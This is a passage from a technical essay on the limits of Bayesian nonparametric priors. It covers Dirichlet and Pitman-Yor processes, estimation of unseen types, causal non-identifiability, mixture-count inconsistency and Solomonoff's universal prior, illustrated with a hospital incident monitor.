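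Diaconis and Freedman advise against "the mechanical use of Bayesian nonparametric techniques". They recommend generating imaginary data, computing the posterior and asking whether it is acceptable, a check they take from Good. The monitor could do this with invented files of spills or fires before relying on any forecast.

### From one report to a sequence of reports

The consistency theorems concern a prior over distributions of a single report, and they assume that all reports are drawn independently from the same distribution. An explanation of the hospital's incidents has to cover the whole sequence of reports. Suppose there are ten reports, each either serious or not. There are 1,024 possible sequences, so a probability function over them has 1,023 free numbers. Under the theorems' assumption the function is exchangeable, which means that a sequence's probability depends only on how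 many of its reports are serious, and this leaves just ten free numbers. A prior that covers every distribution for one report therefore covers very few of the probability functions for ten.

A prior over all distributions leaves out some explanations, including changes in the distribution over time. Suppose 10 of the first 100 reports are serious, and after the hospital changes its supplier, 90 of the next 100 are. A Dirichlet process with α = 1 and a G₀ split equally between serious and not serious gives report 201 a 50 per cent chance of being serious, when the figure should be about 90 per cent under the new supplier. The forecast would also lag behind a steady increase in the proportion of serious reports.

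An adversary breaks the assumption in a different way. Suppose a thief always knows which of two wards the monitor's only guard is in, and steals drugs from the other. The monitor guards the ward with the higher forecast, or ward A when the forecasts are equal, so the thefts alternate between the wards, starting with B. After 100 thefts the forecast is 50 per cent for each ward, and the guard has been in the wrong place every time. The simple rule that the thief goes to the unguarded ward explains every theft, but no fixed distribution over wards can express it, because the probability of a theft in each ward depends on where the monitor posts the guard.

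The monitor could record the date of each report and put the prior on joint distributions of date and harm. Such a prior allows harm to change over time, but no report is dated next year, so a Dirichlet process would take its forecast for that year entirely from G₀. To use past reports in the forecast, the monitor has to assume something about how quickly conditions change.

### Two explanations with the same distribution

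Suppose half the patients on a ward receive a sedative, X. Harm follows in 80 per cent of cases with X and 20 per cent of cases without it. Of all patients, then, 40 per cent receive X and come to harm, 10 per cent receive X and do not, 10 per cent come to harm without X, and 40 per cent neither receive X nor come to harm.

| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| With X | 40% | 10% |
| Without X | 10% | 40% |

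One explanation is that X causes harm. In that case, if the hospital stops using X, every patient has the risk of those who never received it, and harm falls from 50 to 20 per cent. Another explanation is a common cause. In this case, half the patients arrive confused, staff give X to exactly those patients, and 80 per cent of confused patients come to harm whether or not they receive X. Stopping X then leaves harm at 50 per cent, because just as many patients are confused. The common cause does not have to match X perfectly. The table is the same if 90 per cent of confused patients and 10 per cent of the others receive X, and 87.5 per cent of confused patients and 12.5 per cent of the others come to harm.

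Any possible file of reports is equally probable under both explanations, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. If the monitor begins with equal odds, the forecast of harm after stopping X stays at 35 per cent, the average of 20 and 50, whether there are ten reports or ten million. A Dirichlet process over the four cells of the table will estimate their shares more accurately as reports accumulate, but this does not help with the decision about X. If a hypothesis is defined as a set of probability functions over the observations, the two explanations are the same hypothesis.

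*Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026), a guide to causal inference, starts from the two outcomes each patient could have, one with the treatment and one without. A record can contain at most one of them. In the hospital, the patients who did not receive X contribute 10 percentage points to the overall rate of harm without it. The other half's outcomes without X are unknown, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points. Without further assumptions, the reports show only that the rate of harm after stopping X would be between 10 and 60 per cent.

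This is an objection to the prior as soon as someone uses the forecast to choose a policy. If the monitor only needs to forecast harm under the present policy, the objection doesn't apply, because both explanations give the same correct answer.

### Variables that nobody recorded

"All distributions" always means all distributions on a sample space that someone has chosen. Suppose the hospital's file records only the extra days of care for each incident. Incidents on short-staffed nights lead to six extra days on average, and other incidents lead to two. If 30 per cent of incidents happen on short-staffed nights, the average is 3.2 days. A mixture may fit this file well and even find two clusters, centred near two and six days. It cannot connect either cluster with staffing, so its forecast for a night on which three nurses are ill is still 3.2 days. If budget cuts raise the share of incidents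 on short-staffed nights to 60 per cent, the average becomes 4.4 days, and nothing in the file would predict the increase.

The staffing theory implies some distribution of days, and that distribution may well be in the prior's support in the ordinary sense, meaning that the prior gives every neighbourhood of it positive probability. But the prior omits the part of the theory about nurses, which is the part the hospital could act on.

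### What adding causal variables requires

The obvious reply is to put the missing variables into the model. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) defends a general form of this reply. Given a full probabilistic model, including what happens under an intervention, ordinary Bayesian calculation gives a posterior for any causal quantity. When the data alone could never determine that quantity exactly, they can still change its posterior, but some uncertainty generally remains even after infinitely many observations, unless the prior restricts the possible models enough to remove it.

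The monitor could add a variable recording whether the hospital has withdrawn X. If the prior is a Dirichlet process on the enlarged space and the file contains no cases of withdrawal, the forecast for such cases comes entirely from G₀, as it did for next year's reports, even if the file contains millions of ordinary reports. To use those reports, the monitor has to assume some connection between them and the withdrawal cases, for instance that patients who lose access to X will have the same risk as those who never received it. This assumption is false under the common-cause explanation.

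*The How and Why of Bayesian Nonparametric Causal Inference* (2021) recommends nonparametric priors for causal work because they estimate complicated relations well. But it says the most important part of any causal analysis is whether its assumptions are plausible, and that Bayesian nonparametrics, like any other statistical method, "cannot help in this regard".

Another option is to record the common cause. If staff note which patients are confused, the monitor can compare confused patients who received X with confused patients who did not. This requires both groups to exist, so it fails if staff give X to every confused patient and nobody else. The monitor must also assume that there is no other unrecorded common cause, and someone must first have thought of confusion as a possible cause.

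An experiment avoids most of these assumptions. Suppose the hospital withholds X from 20 randomly chosen patients and 4 of them come to harm. This result is 47 times as probable if X causes harm as under the common-cause explanation, so if the two explanations were equally probable beforehand, the probability that X causes harm rises to 98 per cent. A prior over all distributions on the enlarged space can be updated on these cases because they have now been observed.

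Some causal questions remain open even then. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) studies causal models with the same weak topology that defines the support of a Dirichlet process. It proves that any assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones is statistically unverifiable. Suppose a large experiment finds harm in 80 per cent of patients with X and 20 per cent without it. The share of patients who would be harmed with X but not without it could still be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent, depending on how many would be harmed either way. A hospital that wants to compensate the patients harmed by X would need to know that share.

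## Whether data can set the size of the reserve

Even a prior that covers every distribution of recorded harm has to give some probability to types of incident that have not occurred yet, and no report can describe those. The monitor's reserve of 1 per cent could be a conclusion drawn from 100 reports or could just reflect the assumption that α is 1.

Under a Dirichlet process with fixed α, the size of the reserve is almost entirely an assumption, because it shrinks roughly as 1/n whatever the reports contain. With α = 1, the reserve after 100 reports would be 0.99 per cent even if every report had been of a different type. Under Pitman-Yor with α = 1 and d = 0.5, it would be 50.5 per cent in that case.

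The reserve is also only the posterior mean of the missing mass, which is the true total probability of all unseen types, and that posterior can be wide. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for "species-sampling" problems*, by Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet, gives the posterior as a Beta distribution with parameters α + dK and n − dK. For the hospital under the Dirichlet process with α = 1, the missing mass has a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.05 and 3.0 per cent.

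### Letting the file choose α and d

The monitor can treat α and d as unknown. A hierarchical analysis puts priors on them and updates those priors with the data. Empirical Bayes, which Balocchi and colleagues describe as the more common approach, uses the values that make the observed grouping most probable. The table shows the results of applying empirical Bayes to the three files from the earlier comparison with the Good-Turing estimate, assuming that each of the ten common types in the second file has seven reports.

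| File of 100 reports | Dirichlet, best-fitting α | Reserve | Pitman-Yor, best-fitting d and α | Reserve | Good-Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 types, 1 singleton | 0.95 | 0.9% | 0 and 0.95 | 0.9% | 1% |
| 40 types, 30 singletons | 24 | 19.5% | 0.63 and 2.9 | 27% | 30% |
| 40 types, no singletons | 24 | 19.5% | 0 and 24 | 19.5% | 0% |

Fitting α makes the Dirichlet reserve depend on the data through K, the number of types, but the reserve is still the same for both files with 40 types. Fitting the discount d as well gives the two files different reserves, because many singletons beside a few large types are evidence for a large discount.

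The last row shows how much the reserve for the same reports still depends on the family of priors the monitor chooses in advance. For the file without singletons, the best discount d between 0 and 1 is 0, and the reserve stays at 19.5 per cent. If the monitor also allows negative values of d, which imply a finite list of types, the best fit is 44 equally common types, four of them unseen, and the reserve falls to 9 per cent.

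Even when α is fitted to the data, nearly all of the decline in the reserve over time comes from the growth of n. If the hospital reaches 10,000 reports and still has only five types, the best-fitting α falls from 0.95 to 0.43 and the reserve is 0.004 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent if α had stayed at 1.

### What people expect after something new

A fixed α also conflicts with a common intuition. After a monitor sees three new types in a row, a fourth seems more likely, but the Dirichlet rule makes it less likely. Navarro and Kemp (2017) tested this intuition in *None of the above* because John Anderson's 1991 model of how people form categories, a standard one in psychology, uses the Dirichlet rule.

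In the first experiment, 200 online workers judged 29 imaginary insect traps. Each screen listed the insects caught so far at one site, identified only by species codes, and participants used a slider to rate the probability that the next insect would belong to a new species. The lists covered every possible grouping of up to six insects. The analysis used the 158 participants whose answers followed a common pattern and left out those who seemed to have reversed the scale or answered at random.

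Adding an insect of a known species lowered the judged probability of a new species by 9.2 percentage points on average, while adding one of a new species raised it by 7.5 points. The Dirichlet rule predicts a fall in both cases, whatever the value of α. Its best fit had a total squared error of 1.14 across the 29 lists, compared with 0.03 for a Pitman-Yor rule with fixed parameters.

The second experiment tested whether the sizes of the groups matter as well as their number. Another 200 workers saw 32 groupings of 12 insects into between two and ten species. Each additional species raised the judged probability of a new species by 7.3 points. For a given number of species, people judged a new one more likely when the grouping was lopsided, and moving one insect from a common species to a rare one lowered the probability by 0.9 points. This effect is small, but a rule that depends only on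 n and K cannot produce it.

Navarro and Kemp prefer a hierarchical Pitman-Yor model that learns both α and d from the list. It had the lowest error in the second experiment, 0.014, compared with 0.027 for fixed Pitman-Yor and 1.15 for the fixed Dirichlet rule, but a fixed Pitman-Yor rule fitted slightly better in the first experiment. The hierarchical model has four adjustable numbers and might have fitted anything, so Navarro and Kemp simulated it over a wide range of settings. It always predicted effects in the directions that people showed, although the effect of lopsidedness was sometimes close to zero.

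People also combine this information with similarity. In a third experiment, 399 participants sorted objects that varied along one visible dimension. They called a test object new in 47 per cent of cases when it was close to the nearest known object and in 71 per cent when it was far away. They also answered "new" less often after examples were added to a distant category, which hardly anyone chose for the test object. Only the models that learned their parameters reproduced this effect. The rise in expected novelty after a new category did not appear in this experiment, possibly because similarity dominated the judgments.

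A fourth experiment hid the appearance of all but one of the earlier objects, so similarity to the hidden ones could not explain the answers. More examples of known categories again reduced the share of "new" answers.

None of these experiments had a correct answer, so they cannot show that people's expectations are accurate. Those expectations are still reasonable for someone who does not know how varied a site is, because each new species is evidence of variety. A monitor who fixes α rules out this kind of learning, probably without intending to.

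### Which parameter the data can settle

Balocchi and colleagues study how estimates of α and d behave as the file grows, when the data come from a Pitman-Yor process. Estimates of d converge to the true value under both empirical Bayes and the hierarchical approach. Estimates of α do not converge, and the posterior for α still depends on its prior however many reports arrive. They advise caution in interpreting estimates of α.

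The growth of K explains the difference. When d is positive, K/n^d converges to a random limit that varies from one hospital to another. The discount d sets the rate of growth, so a long enough file is enough to estimate it. The concentration affects only the distribution of the limit, and each hospital provides one draw from that distribution.

When d = 0.5, the limit has a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.95 for α = 1, and a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 0.98 for α = 3. If a hospital's ratio settles at 3, either value of α is plausible. A million more reports would make the estimate of this limit more precise but would not show which α produced it.

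If the monitor knows that d is 0, α can be learned, since K divided by log n converges to it, though very slowly. With α = 1, a million reports are expected to contain 14.4 types, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so an estimate of α is still uncertain by about a quarter.

The value of α matters less in large files than in small ones. With d = 0.5 and 2,255 types in a million reports, the reserve is 0.113 per cent whether α is 1 or 3. In the hospital's file of 100 reports and five types, raising α from 1 to 3 raises the reserve from 3.5 to 5.3 per cent. The choice of α therefore matters most when monitoring a new hospital, which has few reports, although α is the hardest parameter to estimate from data.

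### Choosing a prior for α

A prior on α replaces an assumed value with an assumed distribution, and the choice of distribution still affects the reserve. If the monitor gives α an exponential prior with mean 1, the hospital's reserve after 100 reports is 1.0 per cent. Mike West and Michael Escobar used a gamma prior with mean 10 in a 1993 analysis of 74 observations. With that prior, the same 100 reports give a reserve of 2.2 per cent.

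West and Escobar wanted a prior that allowed roughly 8 to 35 clusters in their data. Vicentini and Jermyn (2025), in *Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, object to choosing a prior this way, because one that spreads its probability widely over the number of clusters K for 74 observations does not do so for 7,400. If the analyst readjusts the prior each time, it changes with the size of the dataset, which is especially awkward for a monitor whose dataset grows every day.

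Some analysts instead choose a gamma prior for α with both parameters close to zero, hoping it will be uninformative. Vicentini and Jermyn prove that as both parameters approach zero, the prior probability that all the data form a single cluster approaches 1. If both are 0.01, for example, the average of α is 1, but the prior probability that all 100 reports are of the same type is about 94 per cent. Like a very wide G₀, this prior looks vague but discourages new clusters. Vicentini and Jermyn also warn that improper priors, which do not add up to a finite total, can lead to a posterior that is not a probability distribution.

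They propose choosing the prior by what it implies about the shares of the largest types, which do not depend on the size of the file. A simple version of this idea uses the fact that two randomly chosen reports share a type with probability 1/(1 + α). A monitor who expects half of all pairs to match would therefore set α near 1, and one who expects a tenth to match would set it near 9.

This makes α easier to choose, but it relies on an assumption. The Dirichlet process uses the monitor's answer about common types, such as falls and medication errors, to forecast types nobody has seen. Two hospitals could have the same matching rate and very different numbers of rare types. For example, the file with 30 singletons has ten common types, but a file with fewer common types and no rare ones could have the same matching rate.

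### A limit for every estimator

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can avoid these choices if the aim is a small relative error for every possible distribution of types. Relative error is the error as a fraction of the true value. An estimate of 0.1 per cent when the missing mass is 1 per cent has a small absolute error, but it is too low by a factor of ten. If unseen types are extremely harmful, the estimate of their expected harm is too low by the same factor.

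Their theorem concerns a particular sequence of doubling sample sizes. For any estimator, there is a distribution for which the relative error exceeds a fixed threshold with at least a fixed probability at every size in the sequence. For that distribution, more data therefore never brings the error reliably below the threshold.

The proof uses a distribution in which types become rare very quickly. The most common type accounts for half of all reports. The rest come in pairs, with the first pair accounting for a quarter of reports, the second for an eighth, the third for a sixteenth, and so on. In each pair, one type is three times as common as the other, and either can be the more common one. Suppose 104 reports include only the most common type, both types from each of the first three pairs, and one type from the fourth pair. The missing mass is 5.5 per cent if the type seen from the fourth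 pair is the rarer of the two, and 3.9 per cent if it is the more common.

The same file can come from either distribution, and an estimator must give the same answer in both cases. The two true values differ by a ratio of 7 to 5, so the estimate cannot be within 16 per cent of both. Mossel and Ohannessian generate the two files together so that they are sometimes identical, and show that such an ambiguous file arises with a probability of at least 0.02 per cent at every size in the sequence. For any given estimator, they then choose which type in each pair is more common, one pair at a time, so that the estimator fails at the corresponding size.

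The proof guarantees only a small failure, a relative error of 1 in 10,000 with probability 1 in 10,000, though Mossel and Ohannessian did not seriously try to improve these numbers. The theorem does not prevent a monitor from learning that the missing mass is small, because that depends on absolute error. But it shows that a good relative estimate requires some assumption about the rarest types.

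Earlier work had shown that the Good-Turing estimate has a small relative error in large samples if the shares of the types follow a power law, and for some distributions with lighter tails. It fails for geometric distributions, in which each type's share is a fixed fraction of the previous one's. Mossel and Ohannessian note that a light tail can still be learned if it belongs to a known parametric family.

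Whether the data can determine the missing mass depends on the prior's tails, which are geometric for the Dirichlet process and power-law for Pitman-Yor with a positive discount. Under the Dirichlet process with α = 1 (d = 0), about 37 per cent of very long files contain no singletons, which makes their Good-Turing estimate zero. Even if the monitor knows α exactly, the upper end of the 90 per cent range for the missing mass is about 58 times the lower end, whether there are a hundred reports or a million. With d = 0.5 and 2,255 types in a million reports, the range extends only about 5 per cent either side of the reserve.

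Mossel and Ohannessian prove a parallel result for the probability that the next value will exceed the largest so far. Without assumptions about the tail of the severity distribution, the monitor cannot reliably estimate, in relative terms, how likely the next incident is to be worse than all previous ones.

### Extra clusters when the number of types is finite

So far the monitor has known the type of every report. When a mixture model has to infer the types from harm figures, its estimate of the number of clusters can be wrong even with unlimited data. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, prove this for data from a finite mixture with the same kernel as the model. With α and d fixed, the posterior for the number of clusters does not concentrate on the true number of components. The result covers mixtures of normal, exponential,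 gamma and many other distributions, under both the Dirichlet and Pitman-Yor processes.

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, give a more extreme case. All the data come from one normal distribution with variance 1, and the model's kernel is also normal with variance 1. The posterior probability of a single cluster still goes to zero as the sample grows.

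The cause is that the Dirichlet process prior favours very unequal clusters. If it divides 100 reports into two clusters, the probability that one of them contains a single report is about 20 per cent. If every possible pair of sizes were equally likely, it would be 2 per cent. Splitting one report off from a large cluster therefore lowers the prior probability only slightly, and many different reports could be split off. Simulated data from four components typically produced four large clusters and a few tiny ones.

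Biologists have used Dirichlet-process mixtures to count the populations in genetic samples, including one of 216 impalas from two subspecies. Miller and Harrison warn that officials may rely on such counts for conservation. They regard this counting as a misuse of the models, which remain excellent for estimating the overall distribution of the data because a tiny extra cluster barely changes it.

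Analysts often remove the extra clusters by deleting the smallest ones. A safety monitor cannot do this so easily, because the first report of a new and dangerous type would also form a tiny cluster.

*Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) examines a finite mixture whose number of components is uncertain. If the kernel is correct, the posterior on that number generally converges to the true value. The model favours clusters of broadly similar size, so it produces fewer spurious small clusters but may be slower to recognise a real type with only one or two reports.

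Putting a prior on α can remove the inconsistency within the Dirichlet framework. Miller and Harrison had conjectured that the inconsistency could persist with such a prior. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that it disappears in some cases. With a fixed α, the odds of two clusters against one contain the same factor of α however much data there is. With a prior on α, that factor shrinks as n grows, because data with few clusters are evidence for a small α. In the cases they study, it shrinks fast enough to remove the extra clusters, and the posterior for α converges to zero.

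The conditions on the prior are mild enough that a uniform distribution over any range from zero to a fixed limit satisfies them, but the conditions on the data are strict. The general theorem requires a kernel with a limited range, such as a uniform distribution or a bell curve with its tails cut off, and components far enough apart that they do not overlap. It would not cover falls and equipment failures, since both can add three days to a patient's stay. Ascolani and colleagues suggest that a prior on α may help more widely, but their proofs cover only the theorem's cases and one artificial example with a normal kernel and constant data.

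### Extra clusters from a wrong kernel

Apart from that artificial example, all these results assume that the model's kernel is correct. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) calls misspecification "frequent, perhaps even invariable, in practice". *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) studies the finite mixture with a prior on the number of components. This model recovers the correct number when the kernel is correct, but if the kernel is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of each finite number of components goes to zero as data accumulate.

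The flexible mixture can approximate the true distribution as closely as we like, so the proof uses Schwartz's theorem to show that the posterior concentrates around that distribution as data accumulate. Mixtures with at most five components of the wrong shape stay at least some fixed distance from it, so their posterior probability goes to zero. The same is true for any fixed maximum number of components. If the analyst sets an upper limit on the number, the posterior typically concentrates at that limit.

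Suppose all the reports are falls, and their harm on the doubling scale follows a normal distribution with variance 1.2, while the monitor's kernel has variance 1. The true standard deviation is only about 10 per cent larger than the kernel's, but two overlapping kernels fit the distribution much better than one. After 1,000 falls, the best two-cluster fit typically makes the data about 6,000 times as probable as the best single cluster does, which is enough to justify a second cluster under the priors used earlier. With more data the model will add a third cluster, even though the falls are all of one kind.

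Cai and colleagues saw this pattern in real gene expression data. For any given sample, the posterior seemed to settle on a particular number of components, but that number increased with the sample size. A researcher with only one sample would have seen no sign of trouble. Cai and colleagues conjecture that the same divergence occurs in Dirichlet-process mixtures, but prove it only for finite mixtures. The monitor could avoid the error in this example by learning the variance, but a skewed distribution of harm would cause the same problem for any bell-shaped kernel.

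A wrong kernel can also distort the reserve by splitting one type into several clusters. The extra clusters do not change the reserve under a Dirichlet process with fixed α, but they raise it under Pitman-Yor. With α = 1 and d = 0.5, splitting the hospital's five types into 12 clusters raises the reserve from 3.5 to 6.9 per cent, although no new type has appeared. Extra clusters have a similar effect when α is learned. In both cases the reserve depends on K, so modelling errors can raise it as well as evidence of variety.

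The monitor can often distinguish the two causes by reading the reports in a new cluster. If they describe chemical spills, the cluster represents a new type. If they describe ordinary falls with slightly longer stays, the monitor should change the kernel.

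## Base measures over programs, causal models and theories

A monitor who reads the reports in a new cluster may discover that the kernel is wrong, but the model cannot generate a better one. A defender of nonparametric priors can reply that this limitation comes from the particular base measure. Ferguson's definition allows G₀, the distribution from which each new cluster draws its φ, to range over sentences, causal networks or computer programs as well as numbers. If φ is an entire theory, a new cluster brings a new theory, so the component and theory readings of "explanation" coincide.

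### Objects that nobody has listed

Carbonetto, Kisyński and colleagues (2005), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic*, describe NP-BLOG, a language for writing probability models of worlds with an unknown number of objects. Their main example is a database of citations, where two different strings may refer to the same publication and one name may belong to two authors. The model generates such a database in five steps:

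1. Break a stick to give infinitely many possible authors their shares, and draw a name for each author.
2. Break a second stick for publications, and draw a title for each.
3. For each publication, draw a distribution over authors, centred on the shares from step 1.
4. For each citation, pick a publication according to the shares from step 2 and copy its title with random errors.
5. For each author mentioned in the citation, pick an author from that publication's distribution and copy the name with random errors.

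Inference reverses these steps, working from the messy citations back to the publications and authors. A new draw in step 2 is a publication whose title appears nowhere in the file, with its own probable authors, some of whom may also be new. The model can therefore estimate who will write a future paper.

When objects have several properties, the base measure is the product of the distributions the programmer declared for each property. For the hospital's monitor, the programmer could declare that devices have a manufacturer, an age and a fault rate, and that each equipment failure comes from an unlisted device. The model might then infer that one old pump caused eight of the twelve failures. It could not infer that a software update caused them, because devices in this model have no software.

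Carbonetto and colleagues tested the citation model on four collections of computer science references. It recovered between 84 and 93 per cent of the publications perfectly, compared with 79 to 94 per cent for simple phrase matching and 93 to 97 per cent for a pair of more elaborate systems. The model used only titles and author names, and had no labelled examples. Carbonetto and colleagues value nonparametric priors because they make such models easier to write and compute with. They do not claim that the priors make the language more expressive, since one can always construct a parametric model that does the same job in a specific setting.

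The unknown objects must also be exchangeable. Carbonetto and colleagues give the example of two people's hair colours, which stop being exchangeable once we learn that one person is the other's father. A pump and its replacement would pose the same problem.

### Relations, random programs and grammars

The infinite relational model puts the process over kinds of things and defines each kind by how its members relate to others. *Learning systems of concepts with an infinite relational model* (Kemp, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2006) applied it to kinship systems and political data, among other problems. Goodman and colleagues give a small version in code. Given 12 facts about who talks to whom among six people, the model sorts the people into two groups that talk only among themselves. It draws a probability of talking for every ordered pair of groups, so a third group would add five probabilities: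 one for talk within the group, and one in each direction for each existing group. The model cannot add a second relation, such as who supervises whom.

Goodman and colleagues extend the idea to any procedure that gives random results, using a wrapper that applies the restaurant rule to those results. Joining an occupied table returns a stored result, and opening a new table runs the procedure again. A new cluster can therefore be anything a random program can produce, including another program.

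Adaptor grammars, introduced by Johnson, Griffiths and Goldwater (2006), do this for language. An ordinary probabilistic grammar builds each word independently by applying rules at random. An adaptor stores the words the grammar has already built and tends to reuse them. With a Dirichlet-process adaptor, the probability of building a fresh word follows the same formula as the hospital's reserve. A richer grammar builds words from a stem and an optional suffix and gives each part its own adaptor. Johnson and colleagues applied a version of it to verbs from the *Wall Street Journal*, and it divided 70 per cent of 116,129 occurrences correctly. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as splitting "eased" into "eas" and "ed", which also lets it produce "easing".

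### What the process adds to its base measure

Johnson and colleagues define an adaptor as a function that turns a distribution G into a distribution over distributions "with the same support as G", so the adapted grammar can build exactly the words that the original grammar could. Likewise, in a Dirichlet process over theories, the language used to write G₀ determines which new explanations are possible, and the process controls only how often new ones appear and old ones recur.

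Two extremes support this claim. The first case in any file is drawn directly from G₀, whatever the value of α. If the discount d is raised to 1, a limit that the usual definition excludes, every later case is also a fresh draw from G₀, so the process has no effect.

The grammars themselves provide the best counterexample, because reuse can make something that has never occurred much more probable. Suppose the stem-and-suffix grammar has built "walking", "jumping" and "walked", reusing parts where it could. Every adaptor is a Dirichlet process with α = 1, all 26 letters are equally likely, and every choice between two rules is even. Before the first word, the probability of "jumped" was about 1 in 6.6 billion. After these three words, the grammar builds a fresh word with probability 1/4, gives it a suffix with probability 1/2, and reuses "jump" and "ed" with probability 1/4 each, so the probability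 that the next word is "jumped" is 1 in 128.

This is a large practical gain, even though the support has not changed. Johnson and colleagues also point out that adaptor grammars can express distributions that ordinary probabilistic grammars cannot. But the gain depends on a hand-written rule that words consist of stems and suffixes. If the process stores only whole words and builds every new one from scratch, the probability of "jumped" after the same three words is about 1 in 26 billion, a quarter of what it was at the start. The language of G₀ therefore determines what can be a reusable part as well as what the model can reach.

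A structured G₀ also changes what the reserved probability means, because a new cluster may not bring a new theory. Two clusters never draw the same φ from a continuous distribution over numbers, but they can draw the same theory from a distribution over theories. If G₀ gives probability 0.5 to the simplest theory and one of the hospital's clusters already uses it, each new cluster has a 50 per cent chance of repeating it. With α = 1, report 101 then has a 0.99 per cent chance of starting a new cluster, but at most a 0.5 per cent chance of bringing a theory not yet in use.

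### Three base measures for the hospital

Suppose the monitor considers three base measures. The first ranges over average severities, as in the earlier sections. The second ranges over causal graphs, with arrows from causes to effects, for four variables: nurses on duty, age of equipment, age of patient and extra days of care. There are 543 such graphs without loops. The third ranges over programs that read the recorded fields of a report and compute a distribution of harm. It weights each program by 2 raised to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.

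| G₀ ranges over | What a new draw is | What it can propose | What it cannot propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average severities | A number | Spills typically cost fourteen days | Any reason why they do |
| Causal graphs over four named variables | One of 543 graphs, with a strength for each arrow | Short staffing lengthens stays | A cause outside the four, such as the drug supplier |
| Programs weighted by 2 to the minus length | A rule for computing harm from recorded fields | Harm doubles when fewer than three nurses cover a full ward | A rule that uses a field nobody recorded |

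The second row improves on the first. The model could find an effect of staffing even if the monitor had never suspected one, because the graphs that contain it were in G₀ from the start. But someone had to name staffing as a variable. The model cannot add a fifth variable itself, and doing so would raise the number of graphs from 543 to 29,281. Ordinary reports also cannot distinguish many of the graphs, as with the two explanations of the sedative. The 543 graphs fall into 185 groups whose members allow the same distributions, so only an experiment or a further assumption could separate the graphs within a group.

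Programs can express far more rules, and the prior gives complicated ones less weight. Suppose the program for the staffing theory is 20 bits longer than one that gives all incidents the same bell curve, so its prior weight is about a million times smaller. The typical harm from an incident is six days on short-staffed nights, which account for 30 per cent of incidents, and two days on other nights, with the usual standard deviation of one doubling. If the reports record staffing, each one favours the staffing theory by an average of 0.31 bits, so about 65 reports offset its lower prior weight. If the reports do not record staffing, a program can include a hidden variable that switches between two levels of harm, but nothing links that variable to nurses.

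A Dirichlet process over programs still treats the reports as exchangeable, so a theory about the whole file, such as that the supplier changed halfway through, has to be written as one program that generates all the reports in sequence.

### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in 1964. Suppose a universal computer, which can run any program, takes its input from coin flips. A particular 50-bit program then comes up with probability 2^-50. Solomonoff's probability for a file is the chance that the computer's output begins with that file. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* shows that this is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a Bayesian mixture of all computable hypotheses, each with a prior of 2^-K, where K is the hypothesis's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. If a 100-bit program generates the entire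 file, the probabilities that this mixture gives to wrong next entries add up to at most about 69, however long the file becomes.

The *Treatise* claims that this prior "formally" solves the problem of new hypotheses. The prior already covers every computable hypothesis, so nobody can think of a reasonable one that is missing. When a scientist thinks of a new hypothesis, she gives it the prior it had all along and updates on the old evidence as usual. If she designed it to fit the data, this makes it longer and so lowers its prior.

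That penalty is enough to answer the counterexample with the fair coin, in which someone keeps proposing hypotheses that fit the past tosses perfectly. A hypothesis that gives 20 particular tosses a probability of 1 has to contain those tosses, which takes about 20 bits for almost any sequence. Its prior is therefore about a millionth, instead of a thousandth chosen by the proposer, and this cancels its millionfold likelihood advantage over the fair coin.

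The probabilities that a Dirichlet process reserves for something new add up to infinity over an endless series, so a run of falls is certain to end eventually. The universal prior has no α, and its probability that a run of n falls will end is roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. These probabilities have a finite sum, so a monitor could become almost certain that all future reports will be falls. The run is more likely to end after 1,000,000 falls than after 982,093, because a million has a shorter description. The *Treatise* defends this as reasonable caution about simple numbers, which occur often in a structured world.

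One objection is that program length depends on the computer. Switching to another universal computer changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little in the long run but may matter a great deal for a hospital. If one computer makes the staffing theory 20 bits longer than its rival and another makes it 20 bits shorter, the two computers' prior odds differ by a factor of about a trillion. At 0.31 bits per report, it would take about 130 reports to make up the difference. Choosing the computer therefore amounts to choosing a language for G₀, although the *Treatise* describes the prior as "completely objective".

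The complexity K is also incomputable. Any program for a hypothesis gives an upper limit on its complexity, but no general method shows that there is no shorter one. The monitor can therefore set a hypothesis's prior too low and has to raise it whenever someone finds a shorter program. The monitor's forecast also comes only from the programs considered so far. The *Treatise* accepts that any practical approximation will consider only some of the hypotheses, and correctly replies that this does not affect their universal priors. The remaining programs have a limited total prior weight, but nobody knows how well they predict the file, which is the same difficulty that made the catch-all hypothesis hard to use.

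Many theories also cover only part of the data. The staffing theory predicts the harm of an incident on a given night but not when incidents will occur. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) discusses a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the other bits may follow no computable rule. Kusum reports from earlier work that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this regularity, although a version whose probabilities are rescaled to add up to one does learn it.

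### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against Carnap's hope of defining, once and for all, how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. Suppose a computable method gives a probability for the next observation in a sequence of yeses and noes. We can construct a sequence in which the next observation is "yes" whenever the method gives "yes" a probability below one half, and "no" otherwise. A computer can generate this sequence by running the method at each step and applying the rule. The method never gives the correct next observation more than a 50 per cent chance, however many observations it has already received. Every computable prior therefore fails to learn at least one computable pattern.

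The thief who always robs the unguarded ward follows the same rule. The monitor could add his alternating pattern to the hypotheses, but if he responds to the new forecast, he will produce another pattern that the hypotheses don't include.

The argument does not show that the missed patterns are common. Falls do not depend on the monitor's forecasts, and a sequence built to defeat one method will hardly ever arise by accident. The argument matters most when someone who can see the forecasts wants them to fail, such as a thief, a fraudster or an opponent in a game.

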